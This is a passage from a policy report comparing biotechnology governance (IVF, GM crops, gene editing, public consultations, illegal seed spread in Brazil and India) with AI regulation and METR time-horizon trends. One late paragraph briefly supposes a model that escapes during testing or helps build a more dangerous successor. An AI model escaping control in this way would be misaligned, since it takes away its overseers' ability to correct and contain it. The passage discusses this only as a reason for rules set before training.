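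The EU has largely followed this division for plants. The Commission can revise the numerical criteria for category 1, but it must publish a scientific report showing that the plants would still be equivalent to conventional ones in their changes and risks. Parliament or the member governments then have at least two months to block the revision. The Commission cannot use this power to shorten the list of excluded traits, which reflects a political choice about farming. It still has to write detailed rules on how a breeder proves that a plant qualifies, which it plans to adopt in early 2028, according to its *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*.

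The AI Act similarly lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold, and lists better algorithms as a reason to do so. In California, the legislature has to pass any change to the definitions, though from 2027 a state department must review them every year and recommend changes. If compute requirements fall as fast as in the example above, failing to update the definitions in one legislative session could leave a dangerous model outside the law.

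Delegation is also risky because companies can lobby an expert body out of public view, and a technical revision can exempt a whole class of products with little notice. USDA's experience shows that courts can check this, but they may act late. By the time Judge Donato ruled, developers had held some of their exemptions for years, and he left the exemptions in place. The same could happen with AI if a regulator raised a compute threshold and a court restored the old one only after developers had published the weights of newly exempt models.

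## Why did people accept IVF and reject GM food, and did consulting them help?

Lawmakers can settle a moral limit such as the 14-day rule only if enough people accept it. IVF had public support almost from the beginning, whereas GM food lost much of its support in Europe within a few years of going on sale. Many people thought both technologies were unnatural, so that objection alone cannot explain the difference.

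### How opinion moved

Gallup polled Americans in August 1978, days after the birth of Louise Brown. Kiefer (2003) reports in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* that 93% had heard of her, 60% favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it. The question gave one reason against IVF, that it was "not natural", and one reason for it, that it would let infertile couples have a child. More than half said they would use it themselves if they could not otherwise have a baby.

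In May 2024, 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable and 10% thought it wrong, according to Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*. Even among weekly churchgoers, 63% accepted it. Only 49% of Americans thought it acceptable to destroy the frozen embryos that IVF often leaves over, while 43% did not. People can evidently approve of a treatment without agreeing about everything it involves. Familiarity probably helps. Navigator Research's *Four in Five Americans Say IVF Should Be Legal* found that about a third of Americans know someone who has used IVF.

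European opinion on GM food went the other way. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* tracks the share of people who thought GM food should be encouraged, leaving out those with no opinion:

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66% | 58% | 53% | 35% |
| United Kingdom | 52% | 37% | 35% | 44% |
| Greece | 49% | 21% | 14% | 10% |
| France | 43% | 28% | 23% | 16% |
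| Austria | 22% | 26% | 24% | 23% |

Of all EU citizens surveyed in 2010, 23% supported GM food and 61% opposed it. In the same survey, 64% approved of gene therapy and 63% approved of embryonic stem cell research. The gene therapy and stem cell questions let people approve on condition of strict laws, which makes it easier to say yes, but the gap is too wide for wording to explain all of it.

Europeans therefore had no general objection to altering genes. The purpose of the change also mattered more than the technique in a later survey about possible uses of gene editing, which covered 3,698 people in Austria, Canada, Germany, Italy and the United States. *Towards social acceptability of genome-edited plants in industrialised countries* reports that the most acceptable use was making humans resistant to HIV, the trait He Jiankui had tried to create, and that adding muscle to cattle was less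 acceptable than any of the health-related uses.

### Who gained, and who could choose

Couples who use IVF accept its risks to have a child, and anyone who objects can decline the treatment. The first big GM crops offered shoppers no comparable benefit. They saved farmers money on weeding and spraying, but Victor, a policy scholar writing around 2001 in *Across the Rubicon*, points out that shoppers could not see any saving at the checkout. The same consumers accepted insulin from genetically modified bacteria. In Victor's view, they rejected GM food because they saw a possible risk and no benefit to themselves, not because they were especially ignorant about crop engineering.

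An early British product supports this explanation. In 1996 two supermarket chains began to sell a clearly labelled paste made from GM tomatoes, in a bigger tin for the price of an ordinary one. It sold well and caused little controversy. Later that year American soya began to arrive with GM and conventional beans mixed together. Soya was an ingredient in a large share of processed food, so shoppers could no longer easily avoid GM products, and they saw no benefit from them.

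The 2010 survey also measured support for two ways of making apples resistant to disease so that growers could spray less. Using a gene from another species had 33% support, somewhat more than GM food in general, while using a gene from wild apples had 55%. The visible benefit seems to have raised support a little, and a change that felt more natural seems to have raised it much more.

### Mad cow disease and the supermarkets

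GM soya also arrived at a bad time. For years British ministers had insisted that beef was safe despite an epidemic of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. In March 1996 they conceded that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef. When officials then said that GM food was safe, many Europeans had a recent reason to doubt them.

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviews survey research and reports that people who trust scientists and regulators are more willing to accept GM food, while people who distrust the food industry and trust environmental watchdogs are more likely to oppose it. Trust and acceptance could each affect the other, since someone who dislikes GM food may lose trust in the officials who approve it.

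But lost trust cannot be the whole explanation. The European Commission's survey found that trust in regulators and the biotechnology industry had recovered strongly by 2010, yet support for GM food was lower that year than in 1999 in 14 of the 16 countries with figures for both years. BSE may have helped give GM food a bad reputation that lasted after the original cause had faded. Better education would not have solved the problem either, because most people with science degrees did not support GM food.

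The market collapsed when supermarkets responded to these doubts. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and its larger rivals followed in 1999. Supermarkets also stopped selling the tomato paste. A shop could replace one source of soya with another at modest cost, but it risked losing customers if it was the last to switch. A determined minority of shoppers was therefore enough to change what everyone could buy. Sentience Institute, a research group that studies social change, also finds that the structure of the supply chain influenced how retailers behaved.

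The effect of labels is less certain. The EU began to require them in the late 1990s, and many companies changed their recipes to avoid them. The institute notes that people in countries with compulsory labels are more critical of GM food, but countries where the public is worried are also more likely to require labels. But the American economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found that after Vermont briefly required labels in 2016, opposition to GM food fell there compared with the rest of the country. Labels may reassure people when the labelled products stay on sale.

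Opinion on GM food may have softened since. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* reports that 66% of EU citizens worried about GM ingredients in 2010 but only 27% in 2019. However, the 2010 survey asked about each risk in turn, while the 2019 survey asked people to pick their main concerns from a list, so much of the fall may come from the change of question.

### Grotto's warning for AI

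*Genetically Modified Organisms*, by the former White House cybersecurity official Andrew Grotto, presents this history as "a precautionary tale for AI governance". He describes a technology in terms that fit both GM crops in the 1990s and AI. It reaches the market after long anticipation, with American public money and mostly American companies behind it. Most scientists and policy elites consider the products safe and expect great benefits, while a few commentators warn of planet-wide catastrophe and novelists write about science out of control.

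Expert approval, government support and rich companies did not secure a market for GM crops in Europe. AI companies that assume the public will eventually accept their technology could make the same mistake. A July column in The Manila Times (2026) made a similar point and added that distrust can bring down a technology in a crisis, as when Germany closed its nuclear power plants after the Fukushima disaster.

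The parallel is weaker in two respects. AI's users can see how it benefits them, as IVF patients can, whereas GM soya gave shoppers no visible benefit. Businesses that use AI also have more to lose by dropping it than supermarkets had by dropping GM soya, because AI may save them labour, while GM soya saved grocers very little. Resistance to AI is therefore more likely to come through politics than through businesses withdrawing it.

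Experts also disagree far more about the dangers of frontier AI than they did about the safety of GM food. Public rejection of GM food was mostly a loss if the food was safe, but public resistance to AI could be useful if the next models are dangerous. *Go Mobilize*, a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum whose author has joined AI protests, accordingly treats the campaign against GM crops as a source of tactics for winning a pause in AI development.

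### A city that could say no

Governments and companies often respond to distrust by consulting the public. One of the earliest consultations on biotechnology was also one of the most effective. In June 1976, on the evening NIH published its guidelines for gene splicing, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on plans for such research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," he said.

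The city council asked the universities to hold off on the riskier experiments and appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse and a structural engineer. The board met in public twice a week through the autumn, as Aidinoff and Kaiser describe in Jamieson and colleagues' volume. On some evenings researchers explained their plans to people with no training in biology, and on others advocates of different safety rules debated one another. The council could ban the research altogether if the board failed to produce acceptable rules.

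The board recommended allowing the work under stricter conditions than NIH required, including regular inspections and a five-person city committee on biological hazards. The council adopted the recommendations unanimously in February 1977. Aidinoff and Kaiser point out that this gave companies clear rules to work under. The city became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Having Harvard and MIT there must also have helped, but the rules did not drive the industry away.

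### GM Nation? and the farm trials

Britain held a much larger public consultation in 2003, when it had to decide whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. Since 1998, scientists had been comparing weedkiller-tolerant GM crops with conventional ones on farms across the country, using about 60 fields for each crop. Protesters tore up some of the plants. An official advisory body then recommended a national debate, and the government ran one, called GM Nation?, alongside reviews of the science and the economics.

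Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), the official evaluators, describe its design in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*. Nine preliminary workshops, eight of them made up of people with no prior involvement, helped to choose the questions. For six weeks from 3 June, anyone could attend one of more than 600 meetings, most of which local groups organised. About 20,000 people attended, and the organisers received 36,553 completed questionnaires. Because people with strong views were most likely to attend, the organisers also recruited 77 members of the public to reflect the wider population. These recruits met in ten small groups, spent two weeks looking into the subject and then met again.

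Just over half of participants in the open debate wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* reports that the recruited groups were less certain and preferred delay to a permanent ban. As these groups learned more, they became more convinced of possible medical benefits but also more worried about the risks. An independent evaluation concluded that outright opposition in the country was probably lower than the debate suggested.

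Simple arithmetic shows how far self-selection can distort such a result. Suppose that 30% of the public firmly opposes GM crops and that these people are two and a half times as likely as everyone else to fill in a questionnaire. Their share of the answers is

(0.30 × 2.5) ÷ (0.30 × 2.5 + 0.70) ≈ 52%

Collecting more questionnaires would not correct this. The 77 recruits partly avoided the problem, but even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

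Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006) note in *On evaluating the GM Nation?* that the government had pledged to take lay views into account alongside its experts' views. The debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, had pressed for a public reply because people kept asking him whether the exercise was a smokescreen. He recalls in the Open University's *GM* that the organisers "ran the debate on empty", even after getting twice the budget and more time. Michael Meacher, environment minister until that June, thought the government had been mean with money because it did not want too many people to take part.

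The debate also closed too early, on 18 July, three days before the science review appeared and three months before the results of the farm trials. In those trials, fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and insects to feed wildlife than conventional fields did. The results were better for GM maize, but most of the conventional maize used for comparison had been sprayed with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the EU was about to withdraw.

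In March 2004 the government rejected the beet and the rape as grown in the trials, and approved the maize in principle, with conditions. Bayer, its developer, dropped it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Ministers had replied publicly, as promised, but the decision followed the field evidence far more closely than the debate.

### Three consultations on embryos

The HFEA had a better-defined question in 2012, when ministers asked it to find out what the public thought of mitochondrial donation. It used workshops, a representative survey of about 1,000 people, open meetings, a patient group and an online questionnaire that received more than 1,800 responses. People in the workshops and the survey were broadly in favour. The questionnaire attracted many more opponents, some of whom later complained that the HFEA had given their responses too little weight.

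The HFEA was right not to count the questionnaires as votes, as the arithmetic above shows. An open questionnaire is good for collecting arguments, but a representative survey is much better for measuring support. In March 2013 the HFEA advised ministers that there was general support, provided the treatment was safe enough and strictly regulated. Parliament's vote two years later gave opponents another chance to stop it.

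A citizens' jury on editing embryos had no such link to a decision. In September 2022, 21 people affected by a genetic condition, as patients, relatives or carriers, met for four days near Cambridge, England. They heard from specialists and discussed whether the government should ever consider changing the law to allow editing for serious conditions. Seventeen said yes and four said no. The jury let people who might use the technology give their views, but it could not represent the wider public. No government body had commissioned it, and the law has not changed.

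In South Africa, objections changed policy before the public dialogue began. The National Health Research Ethics Council had included a section on heritable genome editing in its 2024 guidelines. Scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected and asked for wider consultation, and the council withdrew the section in 2025. A national dialogue in Pretoria in October 2026 reached no decision on whether to permit heritable editing, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

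The participants did identify problems that any new guidance must resolve. A laboratory cannot check every cell of an embryo without destroying it, so nobody can yet confirm that an edit has worked in every cell. Lawyers also dispute whether the existing ban on reproductive cloning covers editing. Donrich Thaldar, a law professor, argued that the constitution's protection of reproductive choice should extend to editing, while he and his colleague Sheetal Soni both wanted a legislative process that does not decide the answer in advance. The dialogue opened a conference on cell and gene therapy, which made it suitable for hearing from specialists, but the council will need other events to reach people who would not attend such a conference.

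### Do officials consult only to win consent?

Critics of consultation suspect that officials ask the public only after making up their minds, then use the exercise to present their decision as the public's. GM Nation? gave them good reason to suspect this. Ministers allowed it too little time, separated it from the science and the economics, and never explained how the result would affect policy.

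One way to test the charge is to look for cases in which institutions did something they had not wanted to do. Harvard and MIT had to accept inspections that NIH did not require. South Africa's council withdrew its own text, though in response to organised objections rather than a consultation it had planned.

The consultation on mitochondrial donation is harder to judge. It is weak evidence of public influence, because ministers already had the power to propose regulations and the public's answer suited them. But it was not necessarily a sham, since the survey could have found opposition, which would have made it much harder for ministers to win the vote in Parliament.

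Consultations settled something when a particular decision was still open and the deciding body had to act on the result or answer it publicly. The Cambridge consultation met both conditions. GM Nation? was promised a reply, but the consultation ended before the most important evidence arrived. The embryo-editing jury was well informed, but no decision depended on its answer.

Scale seems to have mattered much less. GM Nation? involved far more people than the Cambridge board and settled far less.

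### Asking the public about AI

AI is less popular in the United States than IVF was in the month after the first birth. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* cites 2026 polls in which 26% of American voters felt positive about AI and 46% negative, and only 10% of Americans were more excited than concerned. The 10% figure exaggerates the hostility, because people could also answer that they were equally excited and concerned. But more than a billion people worldwide already use AI, so dislike does not stop people from using it. A person can find a chatbot helpful and still fear for their job, or resent an employer's use of software to screen applicants, who cannot refuse it.

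Companies have consulted the public about how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules, which overlapped with the company's own by about half. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its commercial models. In January 2026 it replaced those rules with a much longer document that its own staff wrote.

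OpenAI gave ten research teams $100,000 each in 2023 to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people in different countries to judge model answers, and compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The judgements mostly matched the Spec, and OpenAI made some changes where they differed.

Citizens' assemblies have so far had less influence. Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends in early 2024, but EU negotiators had already agreed on the terms of the AI Act in December 2023. In 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with Meta and other companies on a forum in which Americans and Indians discussed AI agents. The companies could learn what people wanted from these agents, but they still made the decisions themselves.

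| Consultation | Who took part | What was still undecided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, 1976–77 | Board of residents, with public meetings | Whether gene splicing could go ahead in the city | Stricter local rules, adopted unanimously |
| GM Nation?, 2003 | About 20,000 volunteers and 77 recruits | Whether farmers could grow certain GM crops | A public reply, but a decision based mainly on field trials |
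| Mitochondrial donation, 2012–13 | Survey sample, workshops and volunteers | Whether to permit the treatment | Parliament permitted it in 2015 |
| Embryo-editing jury, 2022 | 21 people affected by genetic conditions | No decision was pending | No change in the law |
| South Africa, 2026 | Specialists and others at a national dialogue | New guidance on heritable editing | No decision yet |
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Rules for an experimental model | One principle added to its commercial models' rules |
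| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | Wording of the Model Spec | Some changes |

One advantage of the company exercises over GM Nation? was that the organisation asking the questions could change its product within weeks. But participants could influence only a narrow range of choices, such as how a chatbot answers a question about politics or disability. They had no say in whether the company should train a more powerful model, use it internally or release it. The company chose the topic, interpreted the answers and remained free to reverse any change.

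Consulting people after they have adopted a technology can still be useful. The Warnock inquiry began when IVF was already in use, but Parliament could still decide which new techniques to allow because each one needed permission. No jury could realistically take today's chatbots away from their users, but consultation on AI could work similarly if it concerned the next step, such as the conditions for releasing a model with a new dangerous ability, and if a government could enforce the answer.

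Local government comes closest to what Cambridge had in 1976. Data centres need sites, electricity and often water, and in many places a council must approve the building before work starts. Residents can therefore speak to officials who must vote and can still refuse. A council can set conditions on noise or water use, but it has little power over the model a company trains there. It also has less leverage over the developer than Cambridge had over Harvard and MIT, because a developer can build in another county, while the universities could hardly leave.

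## Is AI moving too fast for these methods?

Consultation, expert review and legislation all take time, and AI companies release better models while officials work. Three cases from biotechnology show how long it can take to get from a first alarm or proposal to a finished rule:

- Biologists published their call for a pause on gene splicing in July 1974, and NIH issued its laboratory guidelines in June 1976, 23 months later.
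- The British government set up Mary Warnock's committee on fertility treatment in July 1982. The committee's report came out two years later, as Hansard (1984) records, but the UK Parliament did not pass the resulting Act until 1 November 1990, about 100 months after the start.
- The European Commission proposed its law on gene-edited plants in July 2023, and the EU adopted it in June 2026, 35 months later.

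In all three cases, interim limits restrained the work for at least part of the wait. Biologists paused their own work, British clinics were licensed under a voluntary scheme, and older GMO rules covered edited plants. A slow process does less harm when an interim rule is in force. Where no AI law applies yet, the only interim limits are those companies set for themselves.

*How did we get here?*, a history by the Progress Educational Trust, lists embryo freezing and the use of donated eggs among the advances doctors made while Warnock's committee sat. The 1990 Act could still cover both because it licensed the storage and use of embryos in general.

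### What a time horizon measures

The most common measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

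METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, the value of t at which p is one half.

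An eight-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people eight hours, but its chance of success varies between tasks of that length. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

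### Six doublings or ten

If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) during a process that lasts m months. The last column of the table uses a doubling time of seven months, METR's first estimate, from March 2025.

| Process | Length | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter to NIH guidelines | 23 months | 84-fold (6.4 doublings) | 10-fold |
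| EU plant law, proposal to adoption | 35 months | 840-fold (9.7 doublings) | 32-fold |
| Warnock committee to 1990 Act | 100 months | 230 million-fold (27.8 doublings) | 20,000-fold |

The 230 million-fold growth in the bottom row is too large to be meaningful. It would turn a one-hour task into one that takes a person 26,000 years of nonstop work, which is impossible to time.

The shorter periods are closer to what has happened so far. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. That is about a 27-fold increase in 20 months, or a doubling every 4.2 months, though the change of tasks makes the comparison rough. An agency that started in March 2025 on a process as long as NIH's would still not have finished.

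### What the calculation leaves out

The trend may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, from early 2026, forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their compute on the training method behind the recent gains. A doubling every 3.6 months is still about a tenfold increase a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

Progress could also speed up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at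 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Small errors in the doubling time also matter over a long process. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. That is reassuring about the trend, but a 10% error in either direction would still mean anywhere from 56-fold to 137-fold growth over 23 months.

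An 84-fold longer horizon also doesn't make a model 84 times as capable. McGuire uses a four-month doubling time to conclude that by the 2028 election the best models will be "250 times more capable" than those of 2026. Eight doublings do give 256, but that is the increase in task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

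The link to danger is even weaker. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI could replace or how likely an AI takeover is. A model that can do a week's worth of human work on billing software may threaten nobody, while a short, accurate answer about a pathogen could help a murderer. Longer horizons matter for some dangers, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish. The calculation therefore supports the warning that evidence gathered at the start of a long process will be out of date by the end, but it does not estimate how much risk has grown.

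### Too early or too late

Even an agency that works quickly has to decide when to begin. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the difficulty in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, governments could still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

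The two halves of the dilemma have the same cause. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people use it on a large scale and build it into the economy. By then, firms have invested in it and customers depend on it.

An established technology can sometimes still be controlled, particularly if its users expect something worse than regulation. Britain regulated IVF fairly well despite acting 12 years after the first birth. Embryo researchers had a reason to accept licensing because some MPs wanted to ban their work outright. Europe, by contrast, passed its law on GM crops in 1990, before any were on sale, and then spent years trying to fit gene editing into it.

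Collingridge's answer was that governments should prefer decisions that are easy to correct, keep alternatives open, and choose systems that can tolerate mistakes. NIH's guidelines fit this advice well because they were easy to amend.

AI makes both halves of the dilemma worse, because developers learn late what a model can do and millions of people may be using it within weeks. Governments can still limit dependence. A hospital that can switch between several models, or go back to working without one, can cope if a regulator withdraws a model from sale. Collingridge's preference for many small units over a few very large ones is harder to follow. Frontier AI depends on a few huge data centres, and this concentration makes the companies easier to license and inspect. Spreading the technology out would reduce dependence on any one developer but make the whole industry harder to supervise.

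### Laws that are quicker to change

Lawmakers can do little to speed up learning about a risk, but they can change the rules sooner once they learn something. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) criticises writing a law and leaving it alone for five or ten years. It argues that officials should revise AI rules as they learn, an approach borrowed from environmental management. Biotechnology regulators have already tried several ways of doing this.

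Delegated powers let ministers or an agency change specified parts of a law without a new Act. In 2008 the British Parliament gave ministers power to propose regulations on mitochondrial donation, so in 2015 each House needed only to approve a short text. Passing the 2008 Act had taken a year, and a UK government paper shows that ministers were still completing the secondary rules in 2010. Delegation saved parliamentary time but could not speed up the experiments on mitochondrial donation, so seven years passed before ministers used the power.

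A law can also set a date for its own review. France's 1994 bioethics laws, which cover fertility treatment and embryo research, required Parliament to re-examine them within five years, but Parliament didn't finish the revision until 2004. The 2011 version allowed seven years, and Parliament took ten to pass its successor. A review date puts the subject on the agenda, but legislators face few consequences for missing it.

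Expiry dates are harder to ignore. The American ban on trials of gene-edited embryos lapses unless Congress renews it with the budget. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft, and the full committee restored it within weeks. When a ban expires, the activity becomes legal, but when a licence expires, the activity has to stop. So for AI, delay works against the developer if a licence is about to expire, and against the regulator if a pause is.

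The quickest tool was a standing committee. After 1978, NIH amended its guidelines about every three months on its committee's advice, an interval slightly shorter than one doubling time on METR's estimate. But nearly all of those changes relaxed the rules, and scientists welcomed them. A committee on AI would often need to tighten rules, against the wishes of companies that had already spent money assuming the rules would stay the same.

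Such a committee would also depend on tests that keep up with new models. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. In May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it had to add harder ones. Reuel and Undheim concede that flexible rules have other drawbacks, including uncertainty for businesses and more chances for companies to capture the regulator.

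### The AI Act's own timetable

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The draft sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses, which left no obvious place for general-purpose models, so lawmakers added rules for them during the negotiations. Reuel and Undheim argue that if these models had become popular after the Act passed, it might have been largely ineffective against them.

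The Act entered into force in August 2024, 39 months after the proposal. Duties for many "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). The first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

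The EU postponed the duties largely because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would follow to comply. Handing the details to experts did not make the process fast. The postponement is defensible, because without standards companies would have had to guess how to comply, but people whom such software rejects must wait longer for protection. The amendment took only about eight months from proposal to entry into force, so the EU can legislate quickly, at least when the change gives companies more time.

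Narrow laws can also take effect quickly. California's SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect about a year later, although the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Proposals are plentiful too, with McGuire counting more than 1,200 AI bills in American states in 2025 alone.

### The slower parts of AI

AI may change the world more slowly than it improves on tests. METR's main tasks have answers that a computer can check, which also makes them well suited to training AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that AI progress may not have accelerated in the same way on work that is harder to check. METR's November update included some of this harder-to-check work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the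 results useful.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the boldest version of the argument, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work with AI. Extrapolating from benchmarks, Naam estimated that the best models in September had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. That was 133 times the figure from inside OpenAI, about 12 minutes of human work, and 177 times the figure from Google, about 9 minutes.

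The comparison is shaky because the 26.7-hour figure is a reconstruction from a different index. Naam also acknowledges the objection that some of the workplace tasks may have been impossible. But even if the gap is ten times too large, the models do far worse on everyday work inside these companies than the benchmark trend implies.

Other parts of the industry are slow for physical and institutional reasons. A large data centre takes a year or more to build. Hospitals, courts and ministries need time to choose software, train staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. A government can attach conditions at these points, for example when a company applies to build a data centre or a hospital buys a diagnostic system.

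How much time slow adoption gives regulators depends on the danger. It leaves time to write rules on hiring or medical software, because the harm grows with the number of organisations that use it. It offers little protection against a model that escapes during testing or helps its developer build a more dangerous one, because a company can start using a new model internally on the day it finishes training, with chips it already owns. For those dangers, officials have to set the conditions before training begins, without knowing exactly what the model will be able to do.

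## What happened when restricted seeds and treatments spread anyway?

A government that makes its rules in time can still fail to enforce them if people can get the technology elsewhere. Around 2000, farmers in Brazil and India planted large areas of GM crops before they were legal. In 2016 a baby was born after a New York doctor sent an embryo to Mexico as part of a fertility treatment that American regulators had not cleared.

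### Smuggled soya in Brazil

Brazil's biosafety commission approved Monsanto's weedkiller-tolerant soya in September 1998. Greenpeace and a consumer group sued, and in 1999 a court suspended the approval before anyone had legally planted the crop. *Genetically Engineered Soybeans* (Schnepf, 2003), a report for the US Congress, describes how farmers instead smuggled in seed from Argentina, where the crop was legal and had a large black market. By 2003 modified plants made up about 80% of the soya in Rio Grande do Sul, the southernmost state, and perhaps 10% to 20% of Brazil's total.

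Dawn's *Brazil farmers make first legal GM soya planting* tells how this began in one district. A group of farmers heard of good yields in Argentina and brought back some seed to test. By the 2002–03 season the modified crop covered practically all of the district's 66,000 hectares of soya. Schnepf's figures help explain the speed. A farmer sows about 75 kilograms of seed per hectare and harvests about 2,800, so one hectare's crop can sow 37 hectares the next season. After n harvests, one hectare could become

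A(n) = 37ⁿ

That is more than 50,000 hectares after three harvests. A few smuggled sacks could therefore have started the spread, though it took longer in practice because farmers sell most of their beans.

The state government had its own law against GM seed and took strict measures to stop the crop between 1999 and 2002, according to Inter Press Service, yet the soya spread during those years. The border with Argentina was too long to control closely, and the national government tolerated the trade. Seed companies that obeyed the law lost out. Their representative told Inter Press Service that they would need three years to produce enough modified seed even if it became legal.

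In January 2003 China, the largest importer of soya, rejected Brazil's application to export modified soya, partly because Brazil did not officially recognise that its farmers grew it. Legalisation began that March, when the Brazilian government issued a decree allowing farmers to sell the crop. A second decree, in September, let them plant it for one more season, but only in Rio Grande do Sul, according to Agência Brasil's *Finally, vice president signs authorization for planting of genetically modified soybean crop* (2003). Inter Press Service reported that the vice-president hesitated for three days before signing the second decree and admitted that it "contradicts Brazilian legislation".

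Brazil's agriculture and environment ministers disagreed about GM soya, but both accepted that enforcing the law would mean burning the crop and imprisoning growers. A permanent law passed in 2005 still required approval for each crop. GMWatch's *Illegal GM corn found in Brazil* reports that GM maize, also smuggled from Argentina, was found a month later.

### Illegal cotton in India

In June 2001 the seed company Mahyco asked Indian regulators to approve Bt cotton, which makes its own insecticide against bollworms. The regulators told Mahyco to repeat its field trials. A rival, Navbharat Seeds, was already selling Bt cotton as an ordinary hybrid.

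Press Information Bureau's *Genetic Engineering Approval Committee Meets on Bt. Cotton* (2001), a government statement, records the response. In October, inspectors confirmed that the cotton was genetically modified. By then it covered nearly 11,000 acres (about 4,500 hectares) in the state of Gujarat. On 18 October the committee ordered officials to uproot and burn the crop and work out compensation for the farmers. But the farmers had already picked their cotton twice, and the state government said the order would be difficult to carry out. On 31 October the committee decided that the state would instead buy the remaining cotton, destroy the seed, store the fibre and clear the fields only after the harvest.

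Singh's *Cotton debate* reports that the committee approved Mahyco's cotton on 26 March 2002. Frontline's *Green signal for Bt-cotton* judges that the illegal planting had made the decision "inevitable", but also notes highly favourable results from more than 400 trial sites. The approval came with conditions, which the environment minister listed for the Parliament of India. One required a border of ordinary cotton around each field, which slows the evolution of resistant insects.

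Illegal seed came without conditions and cost less. BioSpectrum names about ten illegal brands that undercut the approved seed's price of 1,600 rupees a packet. Press Information Bureau's *GEAC Gives Its Approval for Largescale Trial of RCH 2 Bt Cotton* shows that regulators were still worried about illegal production in Gujarat in June 2003. Even so, Cotton Grower's *10 Years of Bt in India* reports that about 6.8 million farmers eventually planted approved seed on 9.4 million hectares.

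Both countries legalised the crops after farmers had begun growing them. But Brazil's experts had already approved the soya, and Mahyco had years of trial results, so neither government had to accept a crop that its own scientists thought dangerous.

### StarLink maize and LibertyLink rice

The best-known American cases were accidents. In May 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency licensed StarLink, an insect-resistant maize, for animal feed and industrial use but not for human food. The CDC explains that the maize's insecticidal protein resembled known allergens in several ways. StarLink always covered less than half a percent of American maize land, but it turned up in taco shells in September 2000.

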